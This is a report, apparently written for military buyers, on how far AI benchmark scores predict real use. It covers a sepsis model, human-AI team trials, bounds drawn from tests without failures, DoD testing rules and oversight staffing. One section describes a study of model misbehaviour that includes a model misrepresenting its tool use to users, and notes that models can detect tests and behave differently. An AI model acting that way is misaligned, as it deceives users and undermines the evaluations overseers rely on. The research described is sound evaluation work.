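Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, while the old model ran silently in the background. The new model did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new model, so this time the developer's score predicted performance in use fairly well.

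However, the appropriate decision for a given score differed between hospitals. The researchers found the cut-off for each hospital that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

| Health system | AUC | Cut-off | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, in Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
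| MetroHealth, in Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A score of 30 would set off an alert in Michigan but not at MetroHealth in Cleveland. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's, mainly because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth (1.8% of the visits analysed, against 6.4% in Oregon). If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, and the model had separated patients equally well, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been right.

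The same arithmetic applies to software that looks for vehicles in images. Suppose it detects 95% of vehicles and raises a false alarm on 5% of empty images. If half the images in a test set contain a vehicle, 95% of its alerts are right. If the same software is used over a desert where one image in a thousand contains a vehicle, fewer than 2% of its alerts are right.

The new sepsis model's figures also exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet. They studied how well the model predicted sepsis, not whether its alerts saved lives, and all four sites had tuned it beforehand. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version.

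### When people use the system

A sepsis alarm calculates its score without a user's help, but how well a language model works depends on what its user types and how they use the answer. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and colleagues tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or to a control group that could use any source.

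| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with a language model did no better than the control group on either question. Some left out important details, and some did not follow the model's correct suggestions. Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients had predicted these failures. The officer buying a maintenance assistant would make an equivalent mistake by testing it on complete, well-written fault reports and then giving it to a tired mechanic who types "brakes feel soft".

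Even professionals do not necessarily perform as well with a model as the model does alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the model, and it did not establish why the doctors gained so little.

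One possible reason is that the model on its own received the whole case, while doctors often typed only part of it. But *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined chat logs from two trials and found that doctors who pasted in the whole case scored no higher than those who wrote summaries or asked short questions, so entering more of the case may not be enough to raise doctors' scores.

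Other trials found clear benefits. In *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in written cases. Using GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, though they took about two minutes longer per case. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a system that compared its own diagnosis with theirs and commented on the disagreements. They averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, against 75% with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the assisted clinicians could be due to chance.

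All these trials used written cases instead of patients, and several used models that have long been surpassed. A newer model would probably score higher when tested alone, but that score would not show how much better people would perform when using it.

### Teams of people and AI

Adding a human check to a good AI system may not make it safer, though many buyers assume it will. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to beat both where people were better than the AI. Where the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone, presumably because people overruled some of its correct answers.

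In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same comparisons, from 74 publications. They suspected that the experiments had given people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 tasks and gave participants no feedback on which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 publications included any condition with such feedback.

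The table shows how far the combination was ahead of the better partner, or behind it, in standard deviations.

| What participants received | Combination compared with the better partner |
|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 |
| Feedback | +0.12 |
| Explanations from the AI, no feedback | −0.31 |
| Explanations from the AI, and feedback | +0.30 |

Only the third figure is clearly different from zero. None of the experiments randomly varied whether people got feedback, so another difference between the experiments may explain the pattern. Still, a buyer has reason to be cautious when a vendor offers explanations as a safeguard, because an operator who never finds out which detections were wrong may simply find the explanations persuasive.

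How people and the AI exchange information also seems to matter. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People got 55.5% right alone. They then worked in conversation with either GPT-4o, which got 71% right alone, or Llama 3.1 8B, which got 39%. GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. The 32-point gap between the models shrank to about 8 points in joint use, and given the uncertainty in the estimates, the real difference might be close to zero. An officer who paid much more for the model with the higher benchmark score might have gained little from it.

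Both models helped people even with questions the models could not answer alone. In a second dataset, 1,621 people received the AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply. They gained when the AI was right, but did worse than people without AI on every question it got wrong. The maintenance assistant holds a conversation, but software that draws a box around a supposed tank gives one-way advice, so the officer should not readily assume that operators will catch the software's mistakes.

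These studies mostly measure average accuracy. A human check might still be worth having if it prevents one disastrous error in ten thousand decisions, but an experiment with 30 tasks per person cannot show whether it does.

### What a test without failures can show

Suppose the vehicle finder has completed 300 trials without mistaking an ambulance for an armoured vehicle. The officer wants to know how high the true failure rate could still be.

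If each trial has a probability p of failure and the trials are independent, the probability that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications and credited it to Hanley. The rule is accurate enough when there are more than about 30 trials.

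| Trials, all without failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Whether 0.01% is low enough depends on how often people use the system. A vehicle finder that makes 1,000 identifications a day at that failure rate would make a dangerous mistake about once every ten days.

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The officer would then need about 475 trials, instead of 300, to support a rate below 1%. If the vendor fixes the fault, the earlier trials tested a different product, so strictly the count should start again.

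The trials also have to be independent and representative. Three hundred frames from one flight over one parked ambulance are closer to a single trial than to 300, because whatever causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next. Testing on 30,000 images taken at noon would not show how high the failure rate could be at dusk.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

An accuracy of 99% on 1,000 images means ten mistakes, but the figure doesn't show whether the software overlooked ten distant trucks or labelled ten ambulances as targets. A dangerous error that happens once in 10,000 images lowers average accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points and has a 90% chance of not happening in a test of 1,000 images. To apply the zero-failure rule, the officer needs a definition of each dangerous failure, the number of trials in which it could have occurred, and the number in which it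 did.

An average score can hide dangerous errors. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested how urgently OpenAI's consumer health service would send people for care, using 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The service performed best on cases of middling urgency. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies overall. For some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. An overall accuracy figure would have combined these answers with those about mild complaints, where mistakes matter much less.

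### When testing alone would take too long

Under the rule, very rare failures require impractical amounts of testing. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough. For software that may fail only once in a billion runs, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of three billion runs without a failure.

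These figures apply when testers sample ordinary use and wait for failures. A test that searches for failures can produce evidence much faster, if it separates safe systems from unsafe ones. Kaur imagines an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Withstanding that attack once is about as much evidence of safety as a clean result on 4,400 ordinary prompts, if unsafe models fail on one ordinary prompt in 1,000 and safe ones on one in 2,000. An attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence. Before a buyer can use this method, somebody has to establish the attack's success rates, and those rates don't measure how often a system fails in ordinary use.

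Testers also have to worry about kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. If many kinds have appeared only once in testing, that suggests others remain undiscovered. Good and Turing used the number of kinds seen once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. If 1,000 test sessions reveal 20 kinds of failure, six of them only once, the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind is about 6/1,000, or 0.6%.

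This estimate assumes that the tester decides in advance when to stop. A vendor who checks the result every day and stops when it is good has many chances to get lucky. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper bound that remains valid however often the tester looks. On records of real sessions with coding agents, this bound was tighter than simple bounds based on the older estimate. The basic method still needs sessions that represent future use, but the paper extends it to cases where the mix of test tasks differs from the mix in use.

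### What civilian regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a medical device for its intended use, which specifies the condition, the patients and often the setting. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. The developer had tested it on 900 patients in primary care clinics, where staff would use it, and had set its targets in advance. The software detected 87% of cases, against a target of 85%, and correctly identified 91% of the patients without the disease, against a target of 82.5%. A general "medical AI score" could not have replaced that evidence. The FDA does not require such a trial for every device, and it clears many because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

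Regulators cannot wait for driverless cars to drive 275 million miles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules centre on a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers also need audited procedures for managing safety throughout the system's life and must show that their test environments, including simulations, are credible.

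After approval, the manufacturer keeps collecting evidence. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes duties in the draft to report serious incidents and fit vehicles with safety data recorders. According to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria.

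Whoever writes a safety case may leave out an awkward premise, as Messick complained about Kane's validity argument, and monitoring detects some failures only after they have hurt someone. But a safety case at least requires the manufacturer to explain why good test results should carry over to the road, which reporting a single score does not require.

### Forecasts that came true

Some measurements do predict what happens in use, as with Epic's second sepsis model. OpenAI has published another example. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' real conversations with an earlier model, removed the final answer and had the new model write its own. They counted how often the new answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the model's release, they measured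 the same rates in real traffic.

Across three releases, predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Where a rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts also covers, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

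The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so even a forecast of no change would correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the only release whose forecasts the researchers fixed before they saw the results, the new method was not better overall than assuming the previous model's rates, and it was better mainly for rates that had changed. The same AI graders also judged the answers before and after release, so any consistent error in their grading would affect both the forecast and the measured outcome and go unnoticed.

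In its largest error, the method predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator and present this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. They also note that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million.

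The method's advantage is that its test cases closely resemble real use. This also matters because language models can sometimes recognise a test and may then behave differently. When the researchers asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the records from every conventional test as tests, but only about 5% of the real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

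A buyer without a company's private records can still make similar forecasts. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in about 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Old data from other users is therefore better than no data, but an army would probably get better forecasts from its own records of questions from its mechanics.

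### The military record

The public record on military AI is too thin for a comparison like the ones from hospitals. Material that officials published in 2025 and 2026 rarely pairs a system's test scores with its results in the field. In *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026), Army intelligence adviser Paul Damchik says that automated target recognition has "really earned its place in our ecosystem" and has taken a huge burden off human analysts. He also says that vendors have continually overpromised on automated intelligence analysis. Both statements may be true, but neither comes with a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or an earlier test score, so we cannot tell from them whether any score predicted which application would succeed.

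The delivery figures from the first drone Gauntlet are a check on the companies' factories, not on how the drones perform in combat.

Secrecy is one reason for the gap, since an army that published its software's miss rate would help its enemies. Another is that the right answer may never become known. A hospital usually finds out within days whether a patient had sepsis, but if the vehicle finder overlooks a camouflaged truck, the truck drives away and nobody records a failure. A low count of reported errors in the field can therefore mean either that the software works well or only that nobody could notice its mistakes.

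## What does current defence guidance require of AI tests?

A vendor's laboratory score can contribute to an operational test of a Department of Defense (DoD) system, but it cannot replace one. DoD has had specific rules for the operational testing of AI since 9 December 2024, when *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), written by its testing office, DOT&E, took effect. The rules bind programme managers and the military services' test agencies on every acquisition pathway, including in secret programmes. They concern only testing, so an officer can still use a composite score to compare offers, as far as the source selection rules allow.

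### Four judgments and no total

Testers judge a system on up to four properties.

| Property | What it means for the vehicle finder |
|---|---|
| Operational effectiveness | Ordinary units find the vehicles they need to find |
| Operational suitability | Those units can use the software day after day and keep it working |
| Survivability | It keeps working when an enemy attacks it, including through its data |
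| Lethality | If it guides a weapon, the weapon has the intended effect on the target |

The manual prescribes no overall score and no formula for combining the four properties. Strong detection therefore cannot offset weak security, as it did in system A's average of 75. But testers still have to weigh different considerations within each property. To judge effectiveness and suitability, they consider safety, security, usability, how well people can interpret the system's decisions, and DoD's five ethical principles for AI. No rule specifies how much each should count, and each programme sets its own pass marks.

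Every test plan must include measures of the model such as accuracy, precision and recall. For software that detects vehicles, recall is the share of real vehicles that it finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are vehicles. The plan must also explain how the programme will derive further measures from the system's requirements and mission. This comes close to requiring construct validity, because the programme has to connect its measures to the mission. However, it does not have to show that a model with higher recall leads to better missions. The guidance lists mapping a model's abilities to operational requirements only among the things that a test "may include".

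### The four datasets

The manual divides the data for an AI model into four sets.

| Dataset | Who uses it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers | Teaching the model |
| Validation | Developers | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting its settings |
| Test | Developers and testers | Finding the strengths and limits of the trained model |
| Independent test | Testers only | Judging how the model would perform in operations |

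Developers choose a model's settings to do well on the validation set, so the model's results on that set tend to overstate its performance. "Validation" in this sense has little to do with validity. A vendor that advertises a model as "validated on 50,000 images" may mean only that it used those images to tune the model.

The independent set must share no item with the other three, and testers must not show it to the developers. The manual allows developers to repeat training until the model reaches the required figures, so they can benefit from luck, as the company with ten variants did. Suppose the requirement is 90% recall, every retrained version truly finds 88% of vehicles, and each result has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. One version has a 16% chance of reaching 90%, but the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. The successful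 version would score 88% on average on a fresh set of images.

A withheld set gradually loses this advantage if testers keep reusing it. A vendor who learns the score after every attempt can keep the changes that raised it, without seeing any of the images. The manual does not limit the number of attempts, so a buyer may want to limit them in the contract. The contract should also specify precisely which set is withheld, because one paragraph of the manual calls for developers and testers to share the "test datasets" and another calls for testers to withhold them, presumably meaning the independent set.

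The independent data set must represent real operations and draw on existing sources such as defence planning scenarios. It must cover both new conditions and conditions like those in the training data, and it must allow for faulty inputs. Some or all of the data may be synthetic, but the test plan must identify which.

Even a single figure from a well-made test set can be a hidden composite. Suppose the independent images contain 400 vehicles in desert and 100 in forest, and the software finds 380 of the desert vehicles and 50 of the forest ones.

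| | Vehicles | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| Forest | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 500 | 430 | 86% |

The 86% is an average of recall in the two landscapes, weighted 0.8 and 0.2 by the number of vehicles in each. With equal numbers it would be 72.5%. These weights make sense if the army knows where it will fight and the test mix matches those conditions, but an army that might be sent anywhere needs both recall figures. The manual supports reporting them separately, since it requires testers to gather evidence and explain performance across the whole range of operating conditions.

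Testers must also define what would make the test adequate. The manual suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the real environment. These measures provide evidence about whether the test covers its construct, which is the first kind of evidence on the officer's list. But they are only examples, and a programme could choose weaker measures.

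### Testing the whole system

The manual lists activities that tests of the model alone "may" include, and others that tests of the model inside the complete system "must" include. Testers must examine how the model interacts with the other components and with its operators, and the consequences of its errors. An average over all errors would not satisfy the requirement to examine consequences.

The complete system may not contain the same model that was tested in the laboratory. Developers often compress a model so that it fits on a small computer, such as the one in a drone, and compression can change its answers. The manual requires testers to consider this effect. A score from the vendor's data centre would otherwise describe a different product from the one the buyer receives, as Llama 4's leaderboard score did.

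Testing must also include attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data or disguising objects to fool the model. Test plans must include simulation for rare and dangerous conditions, but simulation can supplement live data only after specialists have checked and accredited it for that use. Simulation partly addresses the problem of rare failures, but it requires a further inference from performance in simulation to performance in the real environment.

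Under the detailed rules on human use, testers look at whether operators can predict what the system will do, notice when it is outside the conditions it can handle, and react in time to prevent harm. They also evaluate response times, the instructions and training material, and how well people and machine perform as a team. Another item, the "existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", is less useful because a soldier can be confident in a system that is usually wrong. A buyer needs operators' confidence to rise and fall with the system's accuracy, which a test can measure by comparing how often they accept correct and incorrect detections.

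The manual does not require programmes to compare operators who use AI with people who do the same job without it. A programme could therefore show that operators and software work well together without finding out whether the operators did better before they had the software.

### Retesting after a change

The manual extends AI testing into a system's years of service, whereas a composite score usually has a date but no expiry date. Each programme must have criteria for when a fielded system needs more testing, and a plan for monitoring changes in the system or its surroundings. Testers must know when and how often the vendor retrains the model, record the versions of the model and its data, and identify what to test again. They must also support ways of returning to an earlier version if a new one behaves badly.

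The programme decides which changes are large enough to require a retest. For the vehicle finder, it might sensibly require a run on the independent images after every retraining, and a new operational test before the army uses the system in a different climate or fits a different camera. A programme in a hurry could set much looser criteria and still formally comply.

Testers may also enlarge the independent set over time. This improves its coverage but makes trends harder to interpret, a problem that monthly hamlet grades also had. If recall falls from 90% in May to 87% in November, the new version may be worse or the new images may be harder. Testers can find out which by running both versions on both sets of images.

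This testing requires access to the vendor's data and models. Programme managers must make sure that testers can obtain the training data, the trained models and the legal rights to use them. Under the manual, test organisations help shape the contract so that it provides this access. If an officer first asks for access after signing, the vendor may refuse or charge for it.

### What the manual leaves out

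The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, such as images with the vehicles already marked. It explicitly excludes generative AI, including the language model in the proposed maintenance assistant, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Even so, test plans under the manual must allow for hallucinations, a fault usually associated with generative AI. DOT&E intended to update the manual once methods for testing the excluded types had matured. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed no change to the manual in a version with entries as late as 10 July 2026.

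The maintenance assistant would still be subject to DoD's parent instruction on operational testing, which covers all systems that DoD obtains through its acquisition system, according to DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*. But no binding rule would require its testers to use a withheld dataset of maintenance questions. This gap matters because DoD's January 2026 strategy calls for deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. Some of DoD's fastest purchases may therefore be of the kind of AI with the least specific testing rules.

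### The developmental testing guidebooks

Developmental testing comes earlier, when a vendor can still correct a fault cheaply. Another DoD office published two guidebooks on it in 2025. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* describes itself as "consensus-based guidance", and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* states that it "is not a directive". A programme can depart from either without asking for an exception.

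| | Status | Vehicle finder | Maintenance assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding | Covered | Excluded, as generative AI |
| AI guidebook, February 2025 | Advice | Covered | Left mainly to later editions |
| Autonomy guidebook, September 2025 | Advice | Covered only as part of a machine that acts on its own | Excluded, as an aid to human decisions |

The AI guidebook states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are unpredictable and small changes in an input can alter them. It warns that these factors, along with frequent changes to the system, make it harder for testers to generalize from particular tests to the evaluations that buyers need. In Kane's terms, the inferences from observed performance to performance under other conditions are weak.

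The guidebook's main remedy is to involve testers from the beginning, so that they can help write requirements that can be tested in practice. "The software shall be ready for combat" fails that standard, while "operators shall find at least 85% of vehicles at dusk, at ranges up to 3 km" probably meets it. The reason for each measure is then established before any vendor has a result to defend. The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish some properties of a system, and early attention to "calibrated trust", a more precise term than the manual's "confidence".

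The autonomy guidebook says that requirements are often incomplete, subjective or untestable. It also says that DoD's measures for teams of people and autonomous machines "are not yet comprehensive or mature", so a precise-looking teamwork score should prompt questions about where the measure came from. The remedies include tests that search for failures, behavioural limits that a separate mechanism enforces while the system runs, and assurance cases, which are structured arguments like the safety cases that civilian regulators ask of driverless cars. An assurance case states which claim a metric is meant to support, so a critic can ask whether it does.

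The AI guidebook is less cautious about dashboards. It describes a wider reform of developmental testing that would enable "near real-time decision dashboards" drawing directly on authoritative data. Such a link would stop a programme office from displaying a figure that conflicts with its own records, but neither the link nor frequent updates would establish that the figure measures readiness.

DoD has issued binding rules for some developmental testing. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) took effect in February and assigns responsibilities and prescribes procedures for testing resistance to cyberattack. GAO has recommended that DoD's weapon testing policies require several practices, including a role for testers in acquisition strategies, repeated rounds of testing and continuing input from users. DoD fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations,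 partly agreed with five and rejected one. Carrying them out would make some of the guidebooks' current advice compulsory.

### MYSTIC DEPOT

In March 2026, DoD and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to build a common system for evaluating AI, under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’*, one part of the request is a harness, the software that connects to a model, feeds it tasks, scores its outputs and reports the results. The other part is a set of government benchmarks to run on it.

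The solicitation covers many of the weaknesses of commercial benchmarks. Companies had to explain how they would break a job down into tasks, set scoring criteria, validate the benchmark, maintain it and make it resistant to gaming. According to ExecutiveGov, the benchmarks should be valid, reliable and able to distinguish levels of performance, with open models as a baseline. Nearly every model passed three of HELM Safety's datasets, so those datasets would have done little to distinguish between models. The harness should also simulate poor or broken network connections and run automated attacks.

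The request goes further on human use than the manual does. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) quotes the requirement to assess whether teams of people and AI "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". This is a demanding comparison, because in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, such teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone.

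Testing people working with AI is also slow, whereas the government wants to assess new models as companies release them. Suppose people complete 70% of a set of tasks alone and 75% with an AI assistant. Testers would need about 1,250 independent attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the assistant raised the figure to 85%, they would need about 120 in each group. An automated harness can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but trials with mechanics take much longer. AI-only scores will therefore probably influence the decision before the team results arrive.

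There is also a tension between validity and breadth. The government wants mission-specific benchmarks, but it also plans to use the harness across many programmes and asks for "broad applicability rather than single-program optimization". These aims are compatible if the harness and the benchmarks stay separate. The same harness can run tests of maintenance advice and of intelligence summaries, but each benchmark is tied to a particular claim about a particular job. Evidence that a set of truck repair questions predicts the work of truck mechanics would not carry over to jet engines, and Cronbach and Meehl would expect the new user to validate the test again for that job.

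Sharing benchmarks also gives vendors more reason to game them. If one benchmark influences ten contracts, a vendor gains far more from tuning a product for it, and the benchmark's faults affect all ten. But ten programmes can also supply ten times as many field results to check the scores against, while a single programme might never collect enough. Shared benchmarks are therefore worth having if DoD records what happens after each purchase and compares it with the scores, and if it doesn't average the scores into a general index just because the harness makes that easy.

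Companies had until 24 March to respond. No award appears to be public, though DoD may have made one. Without a named supplier or published benchmarks, outsiders cannot tell how the government resolved these tensions.

### The NIST platform

A civilian programme may provide part of what MYSTIC DEPOT was meant to supply. In July 2026, the standards institute NIST announced its AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models on data their developers cannot see. Under the programme's plan (NIST, 2026), anyone may apply to take part by submitting a model or a dataset with a meaningful task. Those who supply data receive measurements of how leading models perform on it.

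This arrangement could suit the officer because the army could submit real fault reports from its mechanics, with expert-checked answers, and see how several models handle them. The questions would stay out of the vendors' training data. NIST plans to publish each model's score with the dataset, the task, the metric and a measure of uncertainty, and does not mention an overall index in its plan. Most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed did not include a measure of uncertainty.

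The programme is still very small. It started with three tests and results from one model, and will accept only a few more tests and models in its first phase. NIST hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests and to protect data that are sensitive but unclassified. Its plan does not cover classified data, which excludes much of what a military buyer would want to test. Participation is voluntary, so a vendor who expects a poor result can stay away unless a buyer requires participation in the contract. The platform also does not test how well mechanics work with the models.

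NIST also published a draft method for designing evaluations, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took comments on it until 6 October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage process for building tests around an organisation's own objectives instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. This process is closer to the mission-specific part of MYSTIC DEPOT than to its goal of breadth.

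### Whether DoD has the people

The manual creates a lot of work. A test team must include specialists in AI and its data, someone has to build and guard the independent images, and testing continues for as long as the system is in service. The services' agencies run the operational tests. DOT&E, which has become much smaller, reviews their plans and results for the programmes on its oversight list.

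On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian positions from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 had been filled. The number later rose to 45. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DoD abolished two directorates, one of which included emerging technologies in its work.

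| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian positions | 126 | 45 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal year 2024) | 173 (fiscal year 2025) |
| Programmes per position | 2.1 | 3.8 |

The last row is a rough guide, because the positions include administrative staff and the figures leave out military staff and contractors. But it is consistent with GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), in which the officers who assess individual programmes reported receiving more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. A halted support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

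GAO described a risk but did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught. Programmes left the oversight list for several reasons, including cancellation and completed testing, so the shorter list does not by itself show neglect. Hegseth argued in a memo that the office had redundant functions that slowed weapons deliveries, and he projected savings of $300 million a year. GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes. But a reorganisation that removes unnecessary paperwork can also remove expertise, which AI testing depends on heavily.

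DOT&E oversees few programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a route DoD uses to develop prototypes and field new systems quickly. Military Times reports that in February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on this route, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. DOT&E staff feared that the services might use the route to avoid tests that the law requires. The manual applies to every acquisition route, but DOT&E does not check compliance for most middle-tier efforts.

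The office that promotes responsible AI is short of people too. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that it had filled three of its 10 authorised positions in February 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that officials counted 378 uses of AI across DoD that month. The services and agencies do most of the work of implementing the policy, but the shortage still affects testing directly. The manual refers testers to a responsible-AI toolkit for how to assess the ethical principles, and DoD's Chief Digital and AI Office manages that toolkit. GAO's October 2026 audit recommended that the AI office address its staffing needs for this work.

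According to the same audit, DoD's earlier policy on responsible AI emphasised safety, trustworthiness and ethical principles, and the January 2026 strategy added that responsible AI should use models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. A vendor could now improve its standing by removing a restriction, without making the system more accurate or easier to control. "Responsible AI" ratings from before and after the strategy may therefore measure different constructs.

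Congress has asked for more assessment while the offices that would help with it have lost staff. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 became law in December 2025. Section 1533 orders DoD to form a team from several of its offices to oversee AI models and write a department-wide framework for assessing them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives the deadlines as June 2026 for the team and June 2027 for the framework, which must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. DoD must then assess its major AI systems by 2028, and the team ends by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025).

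The framework could fill the manual's gap on generative AI, and unlike the guidebooks it is backed by statute. But it is due about 17 months after the strategy that called for new models within 30 days of release. An officer who buys the maintenance assistant this winter will have to write much of the test plan without the framework.

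## How can a buyer test a composite score before relying on it?

DoD's framework for assessing AI is not due until June 2027, so programme offices that buy earlier have to design their own checks on a vendor's score. Aircraft maintenance is a good example because inspectors can usually establish whether a part is cracked, and because automation is arriving there quickly. *Robins Depot Adding Humanoid Robots for Aircraft Inspections* (South, 2026) reports that the US Air Force's Warner Robins depot in Georgia, which already inspects aircraft with drones, is about to add humanoid robots.

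Suppose another depot wants to spend less time looking for cracks. Its workers coat each part with a fluorescent dye that seeps into surface cracks, and inspectors examine every part under ultraviolet light. An AI tool would analyse photographs of the dyed parts and flag the ones an inspector should check. Unflagged parts would go straight back onto aircraft. An industry laboratory has given each of two products an "inspection score", the average of four component scores.

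| | Cracks found | Sound parts left unflagged | Part types supported | Ease of use | Inspection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product P | 96 | 92 | 90 | 74 | 88 |
| Product Q | 90 | 80 | 82 | 84 | 84 |

### State the decision and the claim
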